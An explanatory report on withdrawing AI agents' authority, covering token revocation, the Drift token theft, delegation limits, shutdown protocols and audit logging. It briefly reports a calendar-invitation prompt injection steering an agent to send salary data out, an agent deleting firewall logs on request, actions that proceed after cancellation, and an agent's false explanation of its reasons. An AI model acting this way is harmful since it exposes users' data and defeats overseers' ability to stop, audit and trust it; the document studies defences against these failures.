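*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard known as RFC 7009, defines how an app cancels a token. The app identifies itself to the authorization server and submits the token. The server checks that the token belongs to that app, then invalidates it. A server that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. If it supports both, revoking a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens issued under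 the same grant.

A revoked access token may keep working, depending on how the service that holds the data checks it. Some tokens are only a reference number, which the service must check with the authorization server at each request, so revocation takes effect immediately. Others contain the permission itself, with a signature and an expiry time. The service can check these locally, which is faster and works even when the authorization server is offline. But revoking a token doesn't invalidate its signature, so unless the service is notified of the revocation separately, it accepts the token until it expires.

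RFC 7009 was written mainly to remove tokens that are no longer needed, as when a user logs out or uninstalls an app, and Lodderstedt and colleagues say it is not intended to defend against theft. Only the app that owns a token can revoke it this way, so Cloudflare could not have used this method on Drift's tokens, but it later disabled Drift's user account in its own Salesforce system. The server also reports success when an app submits an invalid token, so a success message does not prove that the app cancelled the right token.

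Tokens are not always required to expire, either. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate with each other, did not enforce expiry for its OAuth-based tokens.

### How long a stolen token works

Let L be the lifetime of an access token and D the time between the theft and the moment the issuer revokes the refresh token. If the service checks access tokens locally, a thief who has only the access token can use it for at most L. A thief who also has the refresh token can keep renewing until the revocation, and may have renewed just before it, so the exposure is at most

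D + L.

The table assumes that someone notices the theft after ten days and revokes everything at once.

| Access token | Thief has only the access token | Thief also has the refresh token |
|---|---|---|
| Never expires; service checks for revocation | 10 days | 10 days |
| Lasts one hour; no revocation check | Up to 1 hour | Up to 10 days and 1 hour |
| Lasts five minutes; no revocation check | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 10 days and 5 minutes |

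If a service checked a token that never expires only locally, the thief could go on using it after the tenth day as well.

A five-minute lifetime cuts the exposure from ten days to five minutes if the thief has only the access token. If the thief also has the refresh token, replacing one-hour access tokens with five-minute ones shortens the exposure by 55 minutes out of ten days, or about 0.4 per cent. The short lifetime still helps somewhat, because all access ends within five minutes of revocation, but it does not help anyone notice the theft sooner.

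Drift appears to belong in the right-hand column. The Hacker News reported that the thieves took refresh tokens, and Cloudflare recorded logins between 12 and 17 August. With five-minute access tokens alone, the thieves would have had to keep returning to Drift's systems for new ones to maintain access over that period. Larsen and colleagues do not say how long Drift's access tokens lasted.

A token that expires after five minutes can still leave enough time for a theft. On 17 August, the thieves took just under four minutes to log in to Cloudflare's account and finish the export. A short-lived token would have prevented the days of exploration beforehand, but a thief who already knew what to copy could have succeeded without that exploration.

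### Ways to make access temporary

An agent can go without a token until a task requires one. Surapani and colleagues think the strongest pattern combines a lasting identity record for the agent with narrow, short-lived authority. Drift, for example, could have received a token for one customer's records when a visitor began a conversation and lost it when the conversation ended. Someone who copied all its tokens at night would have found very few that worked.

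Some program still has to be allowed to request these tokens, and a thief who takes over that program can request them too. The issuer therefore needs something to check each request against, such as an open conversation. If the program can obtain a token for any customer at any time, the company has only moved its standing access to that program.

Surapani and colleagues list several reasons to revoke an agent's access, including the end of a task, a change of model or prompt, the removal of a tool, and an unusual pattern of calls. They suggest marking an agent's identity as registered, active, suspended or retired. Suspension suits an unconfirmed suspicion, because an administrator can stop the agent without deleting the records an investigator would need.

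Binding a token to a key makes a copy of the token useless by itself. The agent's software holds a secret key, and the service accepts the token only with proof that the sender has that key. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, notes that the foundation's security profile for high-risk services such as banking requires this binding. Binding would have protected Drift's customers only if the thieves could not also copy the key. If the key had been in the same cloud storage as the tokens, the thieves would probably have taken it too. A hardware device that signs requests but never releases the key is safer, though an intruder could still use it to sign requests while they remained in the system.

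A cruder way to bind a token is by network address. After the theft, Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic should come only from a published list of addresses, and that they should treat any other use of a Drift token as suspect. If customers' Salesforce accounts had already enforced such a list, they would have refused any requests the thieves sent from other addresses, even with a valid token.

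The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework addresses the delay after a revocation by giving companies a common way to notify each other of security events, such as a cancelled session or a compromised account. A service that checks tokens locally can then reject a revoked one before it expires. South describes the result as near-real-time, but every service must be set up to receive the messages and act on them.

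This could have helped with Drift's email tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August, but Google didn't announce until 28 August that it had revoked those for Drift Email. A warning from Salesloft on the 20th might have led Google to act up to eight days sooner. However, Salesloft at first believed the theft affected only customers who used Salesforce, so it might not have thought to warn Google. The framework could not have shortened the twelve days before the first revocation, because nobody could report the theft until someone noticed it.

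### Counting calls instead of minutes

An expiry time limits how long a revoked token keeps working, but not how many calls its holder can make in that time. An agent that makes v calls per second can make up to v × L more calls with a token that has L seconds left. If the token instead allows n calls before the agent has to return to the issuer, the agent can make at most n more, however fast it works.

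If a five-minute token and a 50-call token are both issued just before the revocation, an agent that makes 100 calls a second could make 30,000 more calls with the first but only 50 with the second. For an agent that makes one call a minute, the five-minute token is stricter because it allows only about five calls. The two limits are equal at one call every six seconds. A token that expires at whichever limit comes first restricts both kinds of agent, and it also prevents unused calls from staying valid for months.

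In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated a sales agent that made 100 calls per time step and lost its authority at the start. With a token that expired after 60 steps, the agent made 6,000 unauthorised calls. When the issuer broadcast the revocation, which took five steps to arrive, the agent made 500. With a token limited to 50 calls, it made 50. These results follow from the formulas because the simulated agent always worked at the same speed. In a simulation of a bank's agents, which worked more slowly, a limit of 60 calls allowed 32 unauthorised calls on average, slightly more than the 30 allowed by an expiry time, while a broadcast allowed 15.

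In Parakhin's model, returning to the issuer every 50 calls adds about 2 per cent to the work, and returning every 10 calls adds 10 per cent. The count also needs one shared record. If two services keep separate counts for a 50-call token, the agent can make 100 calls. Zhou and Zhang add that a retried operation should keep the same identifier, which would let the service avoid counting it twice when a connection drops.

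A limit on calls does not restrict what each call does, and Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging ones. The thieves copied Cloudflare's support cases with one bulk job, so a limit of 50 calls would hardly have slowed them. A limit on records would have suited Drift better, because answering one visitor should not require every support case a company has. A thief who has a refresh token can also get a new allowance of calls whenever the old one runs out. Parakhin's limit applies only from the moment the issuer revokes access, and the Drift thieves had done most of their work by then.

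### What temporary access costs

South warns that long tasks can outlast their access tokens. An eight-hour job with five-minute tokens needs 95 renewals. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the software does not try again, the chance of an interruption is

1 − 0.999⁹⁵ ≈ 9%.

An interruption can leave some records changed and others not, so the program that runs the agent should renew tokens a little early and retry after a failure. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that work an agent has already started can also continue after its token ends.

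Frequent renewal also makes every agent dependent on the issuer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers five-minute tokens a workable way to revoke access if transactions are quick, but notes that renewals add delay. Outages are a bigger problem than this delay. If the issuer is offline for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens loses access, compared with about one in six agents with one-hour tokens if renewals are evenly spread. A company could let its services accept expired tokens during an outage, but an attacker who could cause an outage could then keep using a stolen token.

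Sudden revocation interrupts legitimate work too. On 28 August, Salesforce disconnected Drift entirely and then all of Salesloft's other apps, which stayed disconnected until 7 September although Salesloft reported no sign of malicious activity in them. Salesforce also disconnected an app from another company, Klue, in June 2026, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026). Cutting off a whole app is reasonable when nobody knows which tokens are safe, but the disruption gives companies a reason to hesitate. Separate tokens for each customer and task would let them revoke less access.

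The least visible drawback of temporary access is that renewal becomes routine. If software automatically renews a five-minute token for a year, the agent has standing access for a year. Asking a person to approve each renewal would mean 288 requests a day for an agent that works around the clock, far more than anyone is likely to read carefully. It is better to make automatic renewal depend on something that can change, such as whether the visitor's conversation is still open. Once it closes, the next renewal fails and the agent loses access without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

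## Withdrawing authority from long-running and delegated work

A service can refuse to renew an agent's token once a visitor's conversation closes, but by then the agent may have passed on part of its work by starting another agent, queuing a message or reserving something with an outside company. Any of these can still lead to a payment or a change after the original agent has lost access.

### Impersonation and delegation

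Suppose Ana asks an assistant to arrange a business trip. The assistant plans the route and asks a booking agent to find a hotel. Ana has delegated some of her authority to the assistant, which has delegated part of that authority to its sub-agent, the booking agent.

The simplest way to give the assistant access to a hotel site is to let it log in as Ana, which is called impersonation. The site's records then show only Ana, so they don't reveal whether she or her assistant made a booking, and the site can't block the assistant without blocking her too. South recommends explicit delegation instead, in which the token identifies both the user and the agent acting for them. The site can then set a lower spending limit for the assistant than for Ana, and the company can withdraw the assistant's access while Ana keeps hers.

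Sub-agents and teams make authority harder to withdraw. South warned in October 2025 that chains of agents lacked a clear way to narrow authority from one agent to the next. No popular protocol supported an agent that works for a whole team whose members have different permissions.

### Narrowing authority at each step

Under the rule of attenuation, an agent may delegate some or all of its authority but never more than it has. Without this rule, an assistant that may spend 500 euros could create a sub-agent that may spend 5,000.

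Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a system that enforces attenuation. A policy engine outside the model issues a signed token for one action on one resource. An agent can pass a token to a sub-agent in the same session if the policy lets that type of agent delegate to the other. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. The sub-agent's token, marked with primes, must satisfy

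a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

If the assistant's token allows three hotel bookings until 15:00 with d = 2, the booking agent could get one booking until 14:30 with d = 1. AgentCap would reject a token for four bookings, or one that lasted until 16:00. Since d falls with each delegation, the chain can't grow indefinitely.

When the booking agent makes a call, a gateway in front of the tool checks the chain from the newest token back to the original:

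1. It checks the delegator's signature on each delegated token.
2. It compares each token's limits with a copy of the parent's limits, saved at the time of delegation.
3. It checks whether anyone has revoked any of the tokens.
4. It confirms that the policy engine signed the original token.

The gateway repeats the checks on every call and rejects the call if any check fails. Revoking the assistant's token therefore also stops the booking agent's next call, even if nobody knows the booking agent exists.

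In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds. AgentCap also cut attack success on AgentDojo from 33.2 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4, but that benchmark tests prompt injection, so the result is weak evidence about delegation.

The rule has two gaps. The assistant can't narrow a token for all hotels to a single hotel, which would better fit need-to-know, because the resource has to stay the same. The rule also limits each sub-agent only relative to its parent, so an assistant allowed three bookings could pass on three to each of five sub-agents, 15 in total, unless the gateway also counts them against a shared limit. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run organisations to future work.

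Every token in a chain can be valid even though an attacker has taken over one of the agents. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, therefore distinguish the authority D that an agent has received from the part E(t) that it can use at time t, where

E(t) ⊆ D.

If a malicious web page takes over Ana's assistant, the booking agent keeps its D, but a policy can shrink its E(t) to searching without booking. A warning about the booking agent can also restrict the assistant's work on this trip without affecting its other tasks. If required security information is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request by default. Khan and Syed work through examples but report no experiments, and their model depends on another system to detect the takeover.

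### What can happen after an agent stops

Cancelling a task, ending a process and revoking a token each stop something different. In the main agent protocols, cancellation is a request, and an acknowledgement does not prove that all the underlying work has stopped. Ending a process stops one program but not the jobs it has started on other machines. Revoking a token blocks new requests that use it, but not necessarily those a service has already accepted.

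*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, published in September 2026, gives an example in which all three succeed and the work still goes ahead. In a version of that example using Ana's trip, the assistant has queued a booking message and the hotel is holding a room when Ana cancels. The assistant acknowledges the cancellation, its process ends, and the company revokes its token. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker, which needs neither the assistant's process nor its token, picks it up and turns the reservation into a booking.

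The stop controls in frameworks for building agents have similar problems. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six open-source frameworks, using small fixed programs in place of a language model. In all six, at least one configuration let an action take effect after the cancellation had been confirmed to the program that requested it. Five frameworks could pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back that action but not others running in parallel, so a parallel action could already have taken effect by the time the user rejected the plan.

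These gaps matter only if agents run actions in parallel. In 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, an action took effect during an approval pause. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem did not arise, although a prompt injection could trigger it. Some frameworks passed tests that others failed, which suggests better designs are possible.

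Khan's solution is to make every action pass through an enforcement point outside the framework. It holds actions during a pause and rejects them after a cancellation. It blocked every violation found in the six frameworks and added about one millisecond per change, but it cannot stop an action that reaches a service by another route.

### Retiring authority at its root

An external check can stop one agent's late actions, but Ana's trip may involve several companies. The protocol in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* starts from the root, the original grant from which all the later authority comes. Each root has a version number, called an epoch. To withdraw Ana's authority for the trip, the protocol takes four steps:

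1. **Retire the authority.** A central record marks epoch e as retired and moves to e + 1. Nobody can now issue or extend authority under the old epoch. The record also fixes the list of services and messages that the shutdown must cover.
2. **Place a barrier at each service.** Every service that can carry out an action begins to reject attempts made under the old epoch. The barriers don't all take effect at once, so the hotel might accept a booking after the first step but before its own barrier is in place. That booking stands, and the hotel must issue a receipt for it.
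3. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has a unique identifier and needs exactly one recorded outcome. Either another service accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired.
4. **Report the result.** The result is closed, not closed or unknown. The paper's terms are "quiescent", "not quiescent" and "indeterminate".

The third step is necessary because two services can each truthfully report that they have no work left while a message is on its way from one to the other. If S is the set of messages sent under the old authority and F the set with a valid final outcome, the protocol requires

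S = F.

Comparing the numbers of messages would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

The protocol reports "closed" only if every listed service has a working barrier and has accounted for all its work and messages. A known pending booking makes the result "not closed". Missing or contradictory evidence makes it "unknown", and waiting longer does not turn "unknown" into "closed". If the hotel offers no way to inspect or block pending work, the result may stay "unknown" indefinitely, because the company cannot tell from outside whether a booking is still pending.

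The researchers ran 17 scripted cases. Several compared what happened to an action that an agent had scheduled before the shutdown began.

| Shutdown method | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 of 2 |
| Cancel the task and retire the authority | 1 of 1 |
| Cancel, retire and place a barrier | 0 of 2 |

The barrier also held after a restart and against a process working from outdated information. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified in advance, and a separately written checker verified the trace, or record of events, from each case. The researchers then altered traces in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the shutdown, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so they would not reveal the change. The checker rejected all 44 altered traces.

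These tests ran on one local system, with harmless records in place of real bookings and payments. They show that the software follows its design in the chosen cases, but not whether real hotels, queues or cloud services could provide the necessary barriers and receipts, or how long a shutdown would take. Even if the 17 cases were a random sample of real shutdowns, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The 44 alterations were also limited to ones the researchers had thought of.

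The paper's mathematical proof goes further than the tests, but it assumes that the list of services is complete. That assumption is hard to meet when a company's agents can connect to new tools while they work.

### A worker with two sources of authority

Suppose a booking agent works for both sales and finance, and the company withdraws the permission that came from sales. Shutting the agent down would also stop finance's bookings. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding who should lose authority.

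They represent delegation as a graph G, with an arrow from each delegator to the agent that receives authority. Let reach(G) be all the agents that can be reached by following arrows from an original source of authority. If someone withdraws arrow e, the agents that lose authority are

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

When a delegation is withdrawn, an agent loses its authority only if every chain of delegation leading to it includes the withdrawn one. A booking agent authorized through both sales and finance keeps its authority when the sales delegation is withdrawn, because the path through finance remains. Cancelling every delegation downstream of sales would wrongly cut off that agent. A company that traces delegations only within its own systems might miss a sub-agent at another company whose authority came only from sales, leaving it with authority it should have lost.

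When two departments withdraw permission at the same time, the system has to remove both permissions before it works out which agents are still authorised. Suppose sales and finance both withdraw their permission for the booking agent. If the system considers each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other department still authorises the agent, so it revokes nothing even though neither permission remains.

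Liu and colleagues tested VERA's rule on 500 recorded runs of 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common agent framework. In 13 of the combinations, an agent had more than one source of authority. VERA kept the shared agent running in all 320 cases where cancelling everything below the revoked delegation would have wrongly stopped it. But VERA does not deliver the revocation to services, so a service that has not received it may keep accepting a revoked agent's calls.

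The rule also assumes that either department's permission is enough. If a trip needs approval from both, losing one should stop the booking.

Ana's booking may have to stop even if the booking agent keeps running. The agent started the booking with authority from sales and can't simply attribute it to finance afterwards. Under the root-based protocol, the booking can continue only if finance's current permission independently covers the same remaining operation, and the system must switch the booking to that permission in a single step and keep a receipt. Otherwise the booking stops, and the agent continues finance's other work.

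### Permissions that end with part of a task

A coding agent often keeps access to a file for a whole task, even though it needs the file for only part of that time. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that removes this access as soon as the part of the task that needs the file is finished.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to two files. It begins with access to one file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks a contract written for the task and issues temporary permissions to read and edit that file. After the tests pass, PORTICO removes those permissions and rejects any attempt to reuse them. The system runs the tests itself, so the agent can't end or extend its access just by saying whether it has finished.

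Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same times but never removed them. Both completed all ten test runs. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reread a file after access had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. This is to be expected, since removal was the only difference.

Revoking access can prevent agents from finishing legitimate work. In additional tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. Some contracts ended access too early or gave agents no way to regain it, and some agents did not ask for it again. A company that uses such a system therefore needs a quick way to restore access for legitimate follow-up work.

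PORTICO's tests handled requests one at a time. In a system that handles several at once, an agent could receive permission for a change just before its access ends, and the change could take effect just after it ends. To prevent this, the system has to check the permission again immediately before the change.

### A second check when the effect happens

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) places the second check in the service that makes a change permanent. Suppose an agent reads an approval to publish software, and someone revokes the approval while the agent is preparing the release. If the service checks only the software's version, it will still publish, because the software has not changed. To prevent this, the service has to check the approval and publish in one indivisible step, so that no revocation can happen in between.

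The check also has to find a single approval that is both still valid and covers the current version. For example, suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a document, and approval 4 covers version 8 but has been revoked. A program that tests validity and coverage separately could allow a change to version 8 because approval 3 is valid and approval 4 covers that version, even though neither approval meets both conditions.

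This kind of failure has occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published and fixed security flaws in three agent products. In 12, the product did something that the user's approval did not cover. In the other five, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed.

Even a model with good judgement can't follow a revocation it has no information about. Santos-Grueiro gave models tasks in which an approval, or a condition for it, changed partway through. The instructions allowed the model to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service had no second check.

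| Information available to the model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 25 | 30 |
| A tool for checking the current status | 2 | 22 |
| A notice of the change | 1 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 runs, while Sonnet 5.5 used it in only 12, which probably explains most of the difference between them. Even a notice can't help if the revocation comes after the model has sent its final request.

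In a separate coding experiment with five models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 published anything in only 2 of their 32 runs, so the useful comparison comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. With those three, a service without the second check published all 12 changes whose approval had been revoked, while a service with the check published none. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agents then followed their instructions and published to a test environment for which they had separate approval, so the refusal did not waste their work.

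Checking an approval and making the change in a single indivisible step is harder when different companies manage the two. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. Revoking the approval does not cancel a permit already issued, so the action can still go ahead after revocation for up to the permit's lifetime, plus any difference between the two services' clocks. In tests with 16 workers changing separate items, 95.5 per cent of actions on one cloud machine finished within a permit lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all finished within 300. The machines in the tests were close together, so services on different continents would probably need longer permit lifetimes.

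### Revocation and reversal

Revocation stops future actions but does not undo earlier ones. If the hotel took Ana's payment before its barrier was in place, the root-based protocol records the payment and can still report that the authority is closed. Getting the money back is a new action that needs its own permission and may depend on the hotel's cancellation policy.

Revoking all of an agent's access at once can make it harder to clean up unfinished work. Suppose a company cuts off a booking agent's access after it has bought Ana's flight but before it has booked her hotel. The agent can then neither book the hotel nor cancel the flight. An employee, or another agent with permission only to cancel bookings, needs access to deal with the remaining booking. The company should arrange this before the shutdown, since some tickets can be cancelled free of charge for only a short time.

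Information is harder to take back than money. After PORTICO removes access to a file, the file's contents may remain in the model's working text, like the refund agent's order details. Clearing that text does not retrieve copies the agent has sent elsewhere. Cloudflare could replace the tokens it lost in the Drift theft, but a company cannot replace a customer's medical diagnosis, so it has to decide whether an agent needs the diagnosis before the agent reads it.

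## What an audit of an agent requires

If an agent reads a medical diagnosis it did not need, the company should at least be able to find out. In 2025, companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot could not be sure of this, because Copilot sometimes summarised a file for a user without naming the file in the audit log, the record of who accessed what.

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that when Copilot opens a file for a user, the log entry should show which file it opened. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of Pistachio, a security training company, was testing software that reads the log when he noticed that the entry listed no file if a request was worded in certain ways. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this gap to read confidential files without leaving a trace. Korman found it by accident, so ordinary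 users had probably triggered it too.

Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important", the level below "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws. One reason it gave was that customers did not have to install anything. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to notify customers.

That reason applies to the software but not to the log, because a company that checked in June who had read a file may have got a wrong answer, and without a notice it had no reason to check again. According to heise's *AI assistant*, the security researcher Michael Bargury had described the gap at a public conference in August 2024, before Korman reported it. After the fix, a test described in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found that the log listed the files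 Copilot had reviewed.

### A record of every access

An auditor who searches a log for a file and finds nothing can conclude that nobody read it only if the log is complete. Let A be the accesses that took place and R the ones in the log. Completeness means

A ⊆ R.

The auditor sees only R, so the log alone can't show whether this condition holds.

The surest way to record every call is to have the enforcement point write the log, since every call has to pass through it. It should record the request before forwarding the call and add the result afterwards. If it wrote everything at the end, a crash could leave a payment with no record. When the log is unavailable, the enforcement point has to either refuse calls or let them through unrecorded. Refusing is better for payments, but a shop might accept a few unrecorded checks of delivery dates.

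An agent can also get a file's text without opening the file, for example from a search index or its own memory. These sources need recording points too, or the log could show one read when the agent used the text ten times.

A second log, kept by the service that stores the files, can reveal gaps. Suppose the agent's gateway recorded 950 reads in a day, the file service recorded 900, and 855 appear in both logs. If each log misses reads independently of the other, the true total is about

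950 × 900 / 855 = 1,000.

The two logs together contain 995 different reads, so about five are missing from both. If the logs share a faulty component, they will tend to miss the same reads, and the true number missing from both will be higher than this estimate.

A company can also make test requests and check that each appears in the log. The Copilot gap depended on how the user worded a request, so repeating one standard request might never have revealed it.

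### The agent, the user and the chain between them

An entry also has to identify who was responsible. Microsoft's list of the main fields in Copilot's audit records includes the user, the agent's name and version, each resource Copilot accessed, what it did there, and any policy that blocked it. Copilot's reads have their own type of entry, which distinguishes them from the user opening a file directly. Korman considers this separation correct. The distinction is lost if an agent logs in as its user.

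A service may recognise an agent's credential even though nobody can trace the call to a task that a person authorised. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap and consider such calls more dangerous than calls without a credential, because they look legitimate. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, a company can trace every call to the agent's role but not to the person the agent was working for. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

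When an agent uses sub-agents, the record needs to include the whole delegation chain as it stood at the time of the call. Signed delegation tokens can carry this chain, but only if every agent adds its part. The companies involved may also keep logs in different formats, and their clocks may not match. If a hotel's clock is two minutes slow, its log could show a payment as made before the customer approved it. A task identifier included in every call lets an auditor match the entries without relying on the clocks.

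### The record of one refund

The shop's refund agent handled the complaint about a broken lamp and proposed a refund of 38 euros. The employee in charge, here called E27, approved and paid it. The table shows what the log should contain about this refund.

| Field | Entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Proposed 10:42, approved 10:45, paid 10:46 | Did the approval come before the payment? |
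| Agent | Refund agent, version 12, and the version of its model | Which other refunds did this version propose? |
| User | Employee E27 | For whom was the agent working? |
| Delegation chain | Shop, then E27, then the refund agent | Did E27 have the authority to use the agent for this? |
| Operation | Propose a refund | Did the agent suggest the payment or make it? |
| Arguments | 38 euros, to the original payment method | How much money, and where was it to go? |
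| Object | Order 7042 | Has the shop refunded this order before? |
| Stated purpose | Settle the complaint in ticket 318 | Why was the agent working on this order? |
| Sources | The complaint and order 7042, both read at 10:41 | What could have influenced the proposal? |
| Rule | Grant for ticket 318; refund rules, version 7 | Which limit applied that day? |
| Decision | Allowed; 38 of 50 euros used | Did the enforcement point check the total? |
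| Approval | E27 approved this exact proposal | Who accepted the customer's claim? |
| Result | E27's payment succeeded | Did the customer get the money? |

The enforcement point should record the proposal, the decision, the approval and the payment as separate log entries with a shared identifier. If it edited an earlier entry to add the approval, an auditor could not distinguish that change from tampering.

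It is easy to forget to log the rule version. If the shop lowers its limit a week later from 50 euros to 30, an auditor who has only the current rules would wrongly conclude that the agent's 38-euro payment exceeded its limit. Recording the result matters most when something goes wrong. If the connection drops during the payment and the log shows only the approval, the shop can't tell whether paying again would correct a failure or give the customer 76 euros.

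A complete record shows that E27 accepted the claim and what the agent had read, so an investigator knows whom to ask and which complaint to check, but it does not establish whether the lamp was broken.

An auditor could answer only some of these questions about a file from Copilot's records. The common fields Microsoft lists include the user, the agent and the object, but not a stated purpose or an approval.

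### Refusals, approvals and changes to permissions

A log of only successful calls would omit most failed attacks. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent tries to fetch the salary and then to send an email. The enforcement point refuses both calls because the agent has permission only to read the calendar for this task.

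A log without refusals would show only that the agent read a calendar. If the log includes refusals, an investigator can see both attempts and the invitation that prompted them, and can search other employees' calendars for the same text. Refusals also reveal permissions that are too narrow. If the enforcement point refuses the same harmless call fifty times a week, the company should probably allow it.

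The log should record what the user saw when approving an action and what the approval covered. Claude Code, for example, lets users answer "yes" or "don't ask again". If the log records both as "approved", an auditor can't tell from it why the agent ran a similar command a month later without asking.

Someone who can change an agent's permissions may also be able to turn off its log. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a weakness in Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August and September 2025, the audit log omitted four kinds of change that Microsoft had documented as logged: changing an agent's login requirement, changing its conversation logging, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version.

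An intruder with permission to edit an agent could have removed the login requirement, disabled conversation logging and published the modified agent. The intruder could then have questioned it anonymously about internal data. These conversations would also have been absent from the separate audit log, which records only conversations with logged-in users.

Datadog confirmed in October that Microsoft had fixed all four omissions. In November two of them were back, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells software that analyses such logs, but customers can repeat its published test procedure. Customers who tested only in October would have wrongly believed in November that all four omissions were still fixed.

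### Hash chains

An agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence of a mistake, and so can anyone who takes control of the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, issued by six cyber security agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete files anywhere on the system. The agencies advise organisations to run agents where they have no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete audit records until a person has approved it.

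Those measures do not protect against an administrator or an intruder who reaches the log by another route. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Let H be a hash function, which computes a text's fingerprint, and let eᵢ be entry number i in the log. The program that writes the log computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ again joins the pieces and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint therefore depends on its own entry and on every entry before it.

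Suppose the refund proposal is entry 5 and someone later changes 38 euros to 88. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets an h₅ that doesn't match the stored one. If the forger also replaces the stored h₅, the mismatch moves to h₆, which was computed from the old h₅. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also causes a mismatch.

However, the hash function is public, so someone who can rewrite the whole log can change entry 5 and recompute every later fingerprint. An ordinary computer can do this for a million entries in seconds. The chain will then be consistent even though it contains a false entry. The company therefore has to store recent fingerprints somewhere the forger cannot change them, such as with an outside auditor or in a public ledger.

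The more often a shop sends its auditor a fingerprint of its log, the less a forger can rewrite undetected. If the shop sends one every hour, on the hour, an intruder at 10:50 could still alter the record of a 10:46 refund without contradicting anything the auditor holds. The intruder could also delete the latest entries, because a shortened chain of entries is still consistent.

A matching chain proves that nobody has altered the entries up to the last fingerprint stored elsewhere, but not that those entries were true or that the log contained everything that happened. If Microsoft had put Copilot's audit records in a hash chain, the chain would have preserved entries with no file names.

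In February 2026, Booth and colleagues at NIST asked how organisations could get records of agents' actions and intent that others can check and nobody can secretly change. Intent is much harder to record than actions. For actions, the best available approach is to have a separate program, rather than the agent, write the log, chain the entries and send their fingerprints elsewhere.

### An agent's explanation of its reasons

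Suppose the shop asks its agent why it proposed the refund, and the agent answers that the customer's photograph showed a broken lamp. The log lists the complaint and the order as the only sources, so the agent never opened a photograph and the explanation is false. If the log listed a photograph, the explanation would be possible but unproven, because the agent might have proposed the same amount even if it hadn't seen the photograph.

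A model generates an explanation of its actions in the same way as its other text, by producing words that fit the conversation. PocketOS's agent said it had guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. That statement was only a lead for the investigation, while the request to Railway was evidence of the deletion. A log should therefore label an explanation as the agent's statement and keep it separate from what the enforcement point recorded.

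An investigator can test an explanation by running the same task again without the photograph. If the agent still proposes 38 euros, the photograph probably was not the reason. The investigator needs several runs with the photograph and several without it because, as the six agencies point out, agents can act differently even when the prompts appear identical. The investigator also needs the old versions of the model and its instructions, which is why the record includes them.

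The agencies recommend recording an agent's internal reasoning along with its tool calls and decisions. If an agent writes that it will check one order and then requests two hundred, monitoring software can flag the mismatch. But when the written reasoning matches the action, that does not prove the reasoning caused it.

The same caution applies to human approvals. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed an approval from proof that the person intended its consequences. Cryptography can reliably prove the signature, but proving intent is an open problem when someone approves a broad goal and a model chooses the steps. E27's approval of one proposal for 38 euros is better evidence of intent than a general instruction to settle complaints would be, but E27 may still have approved it without reading it.

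### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

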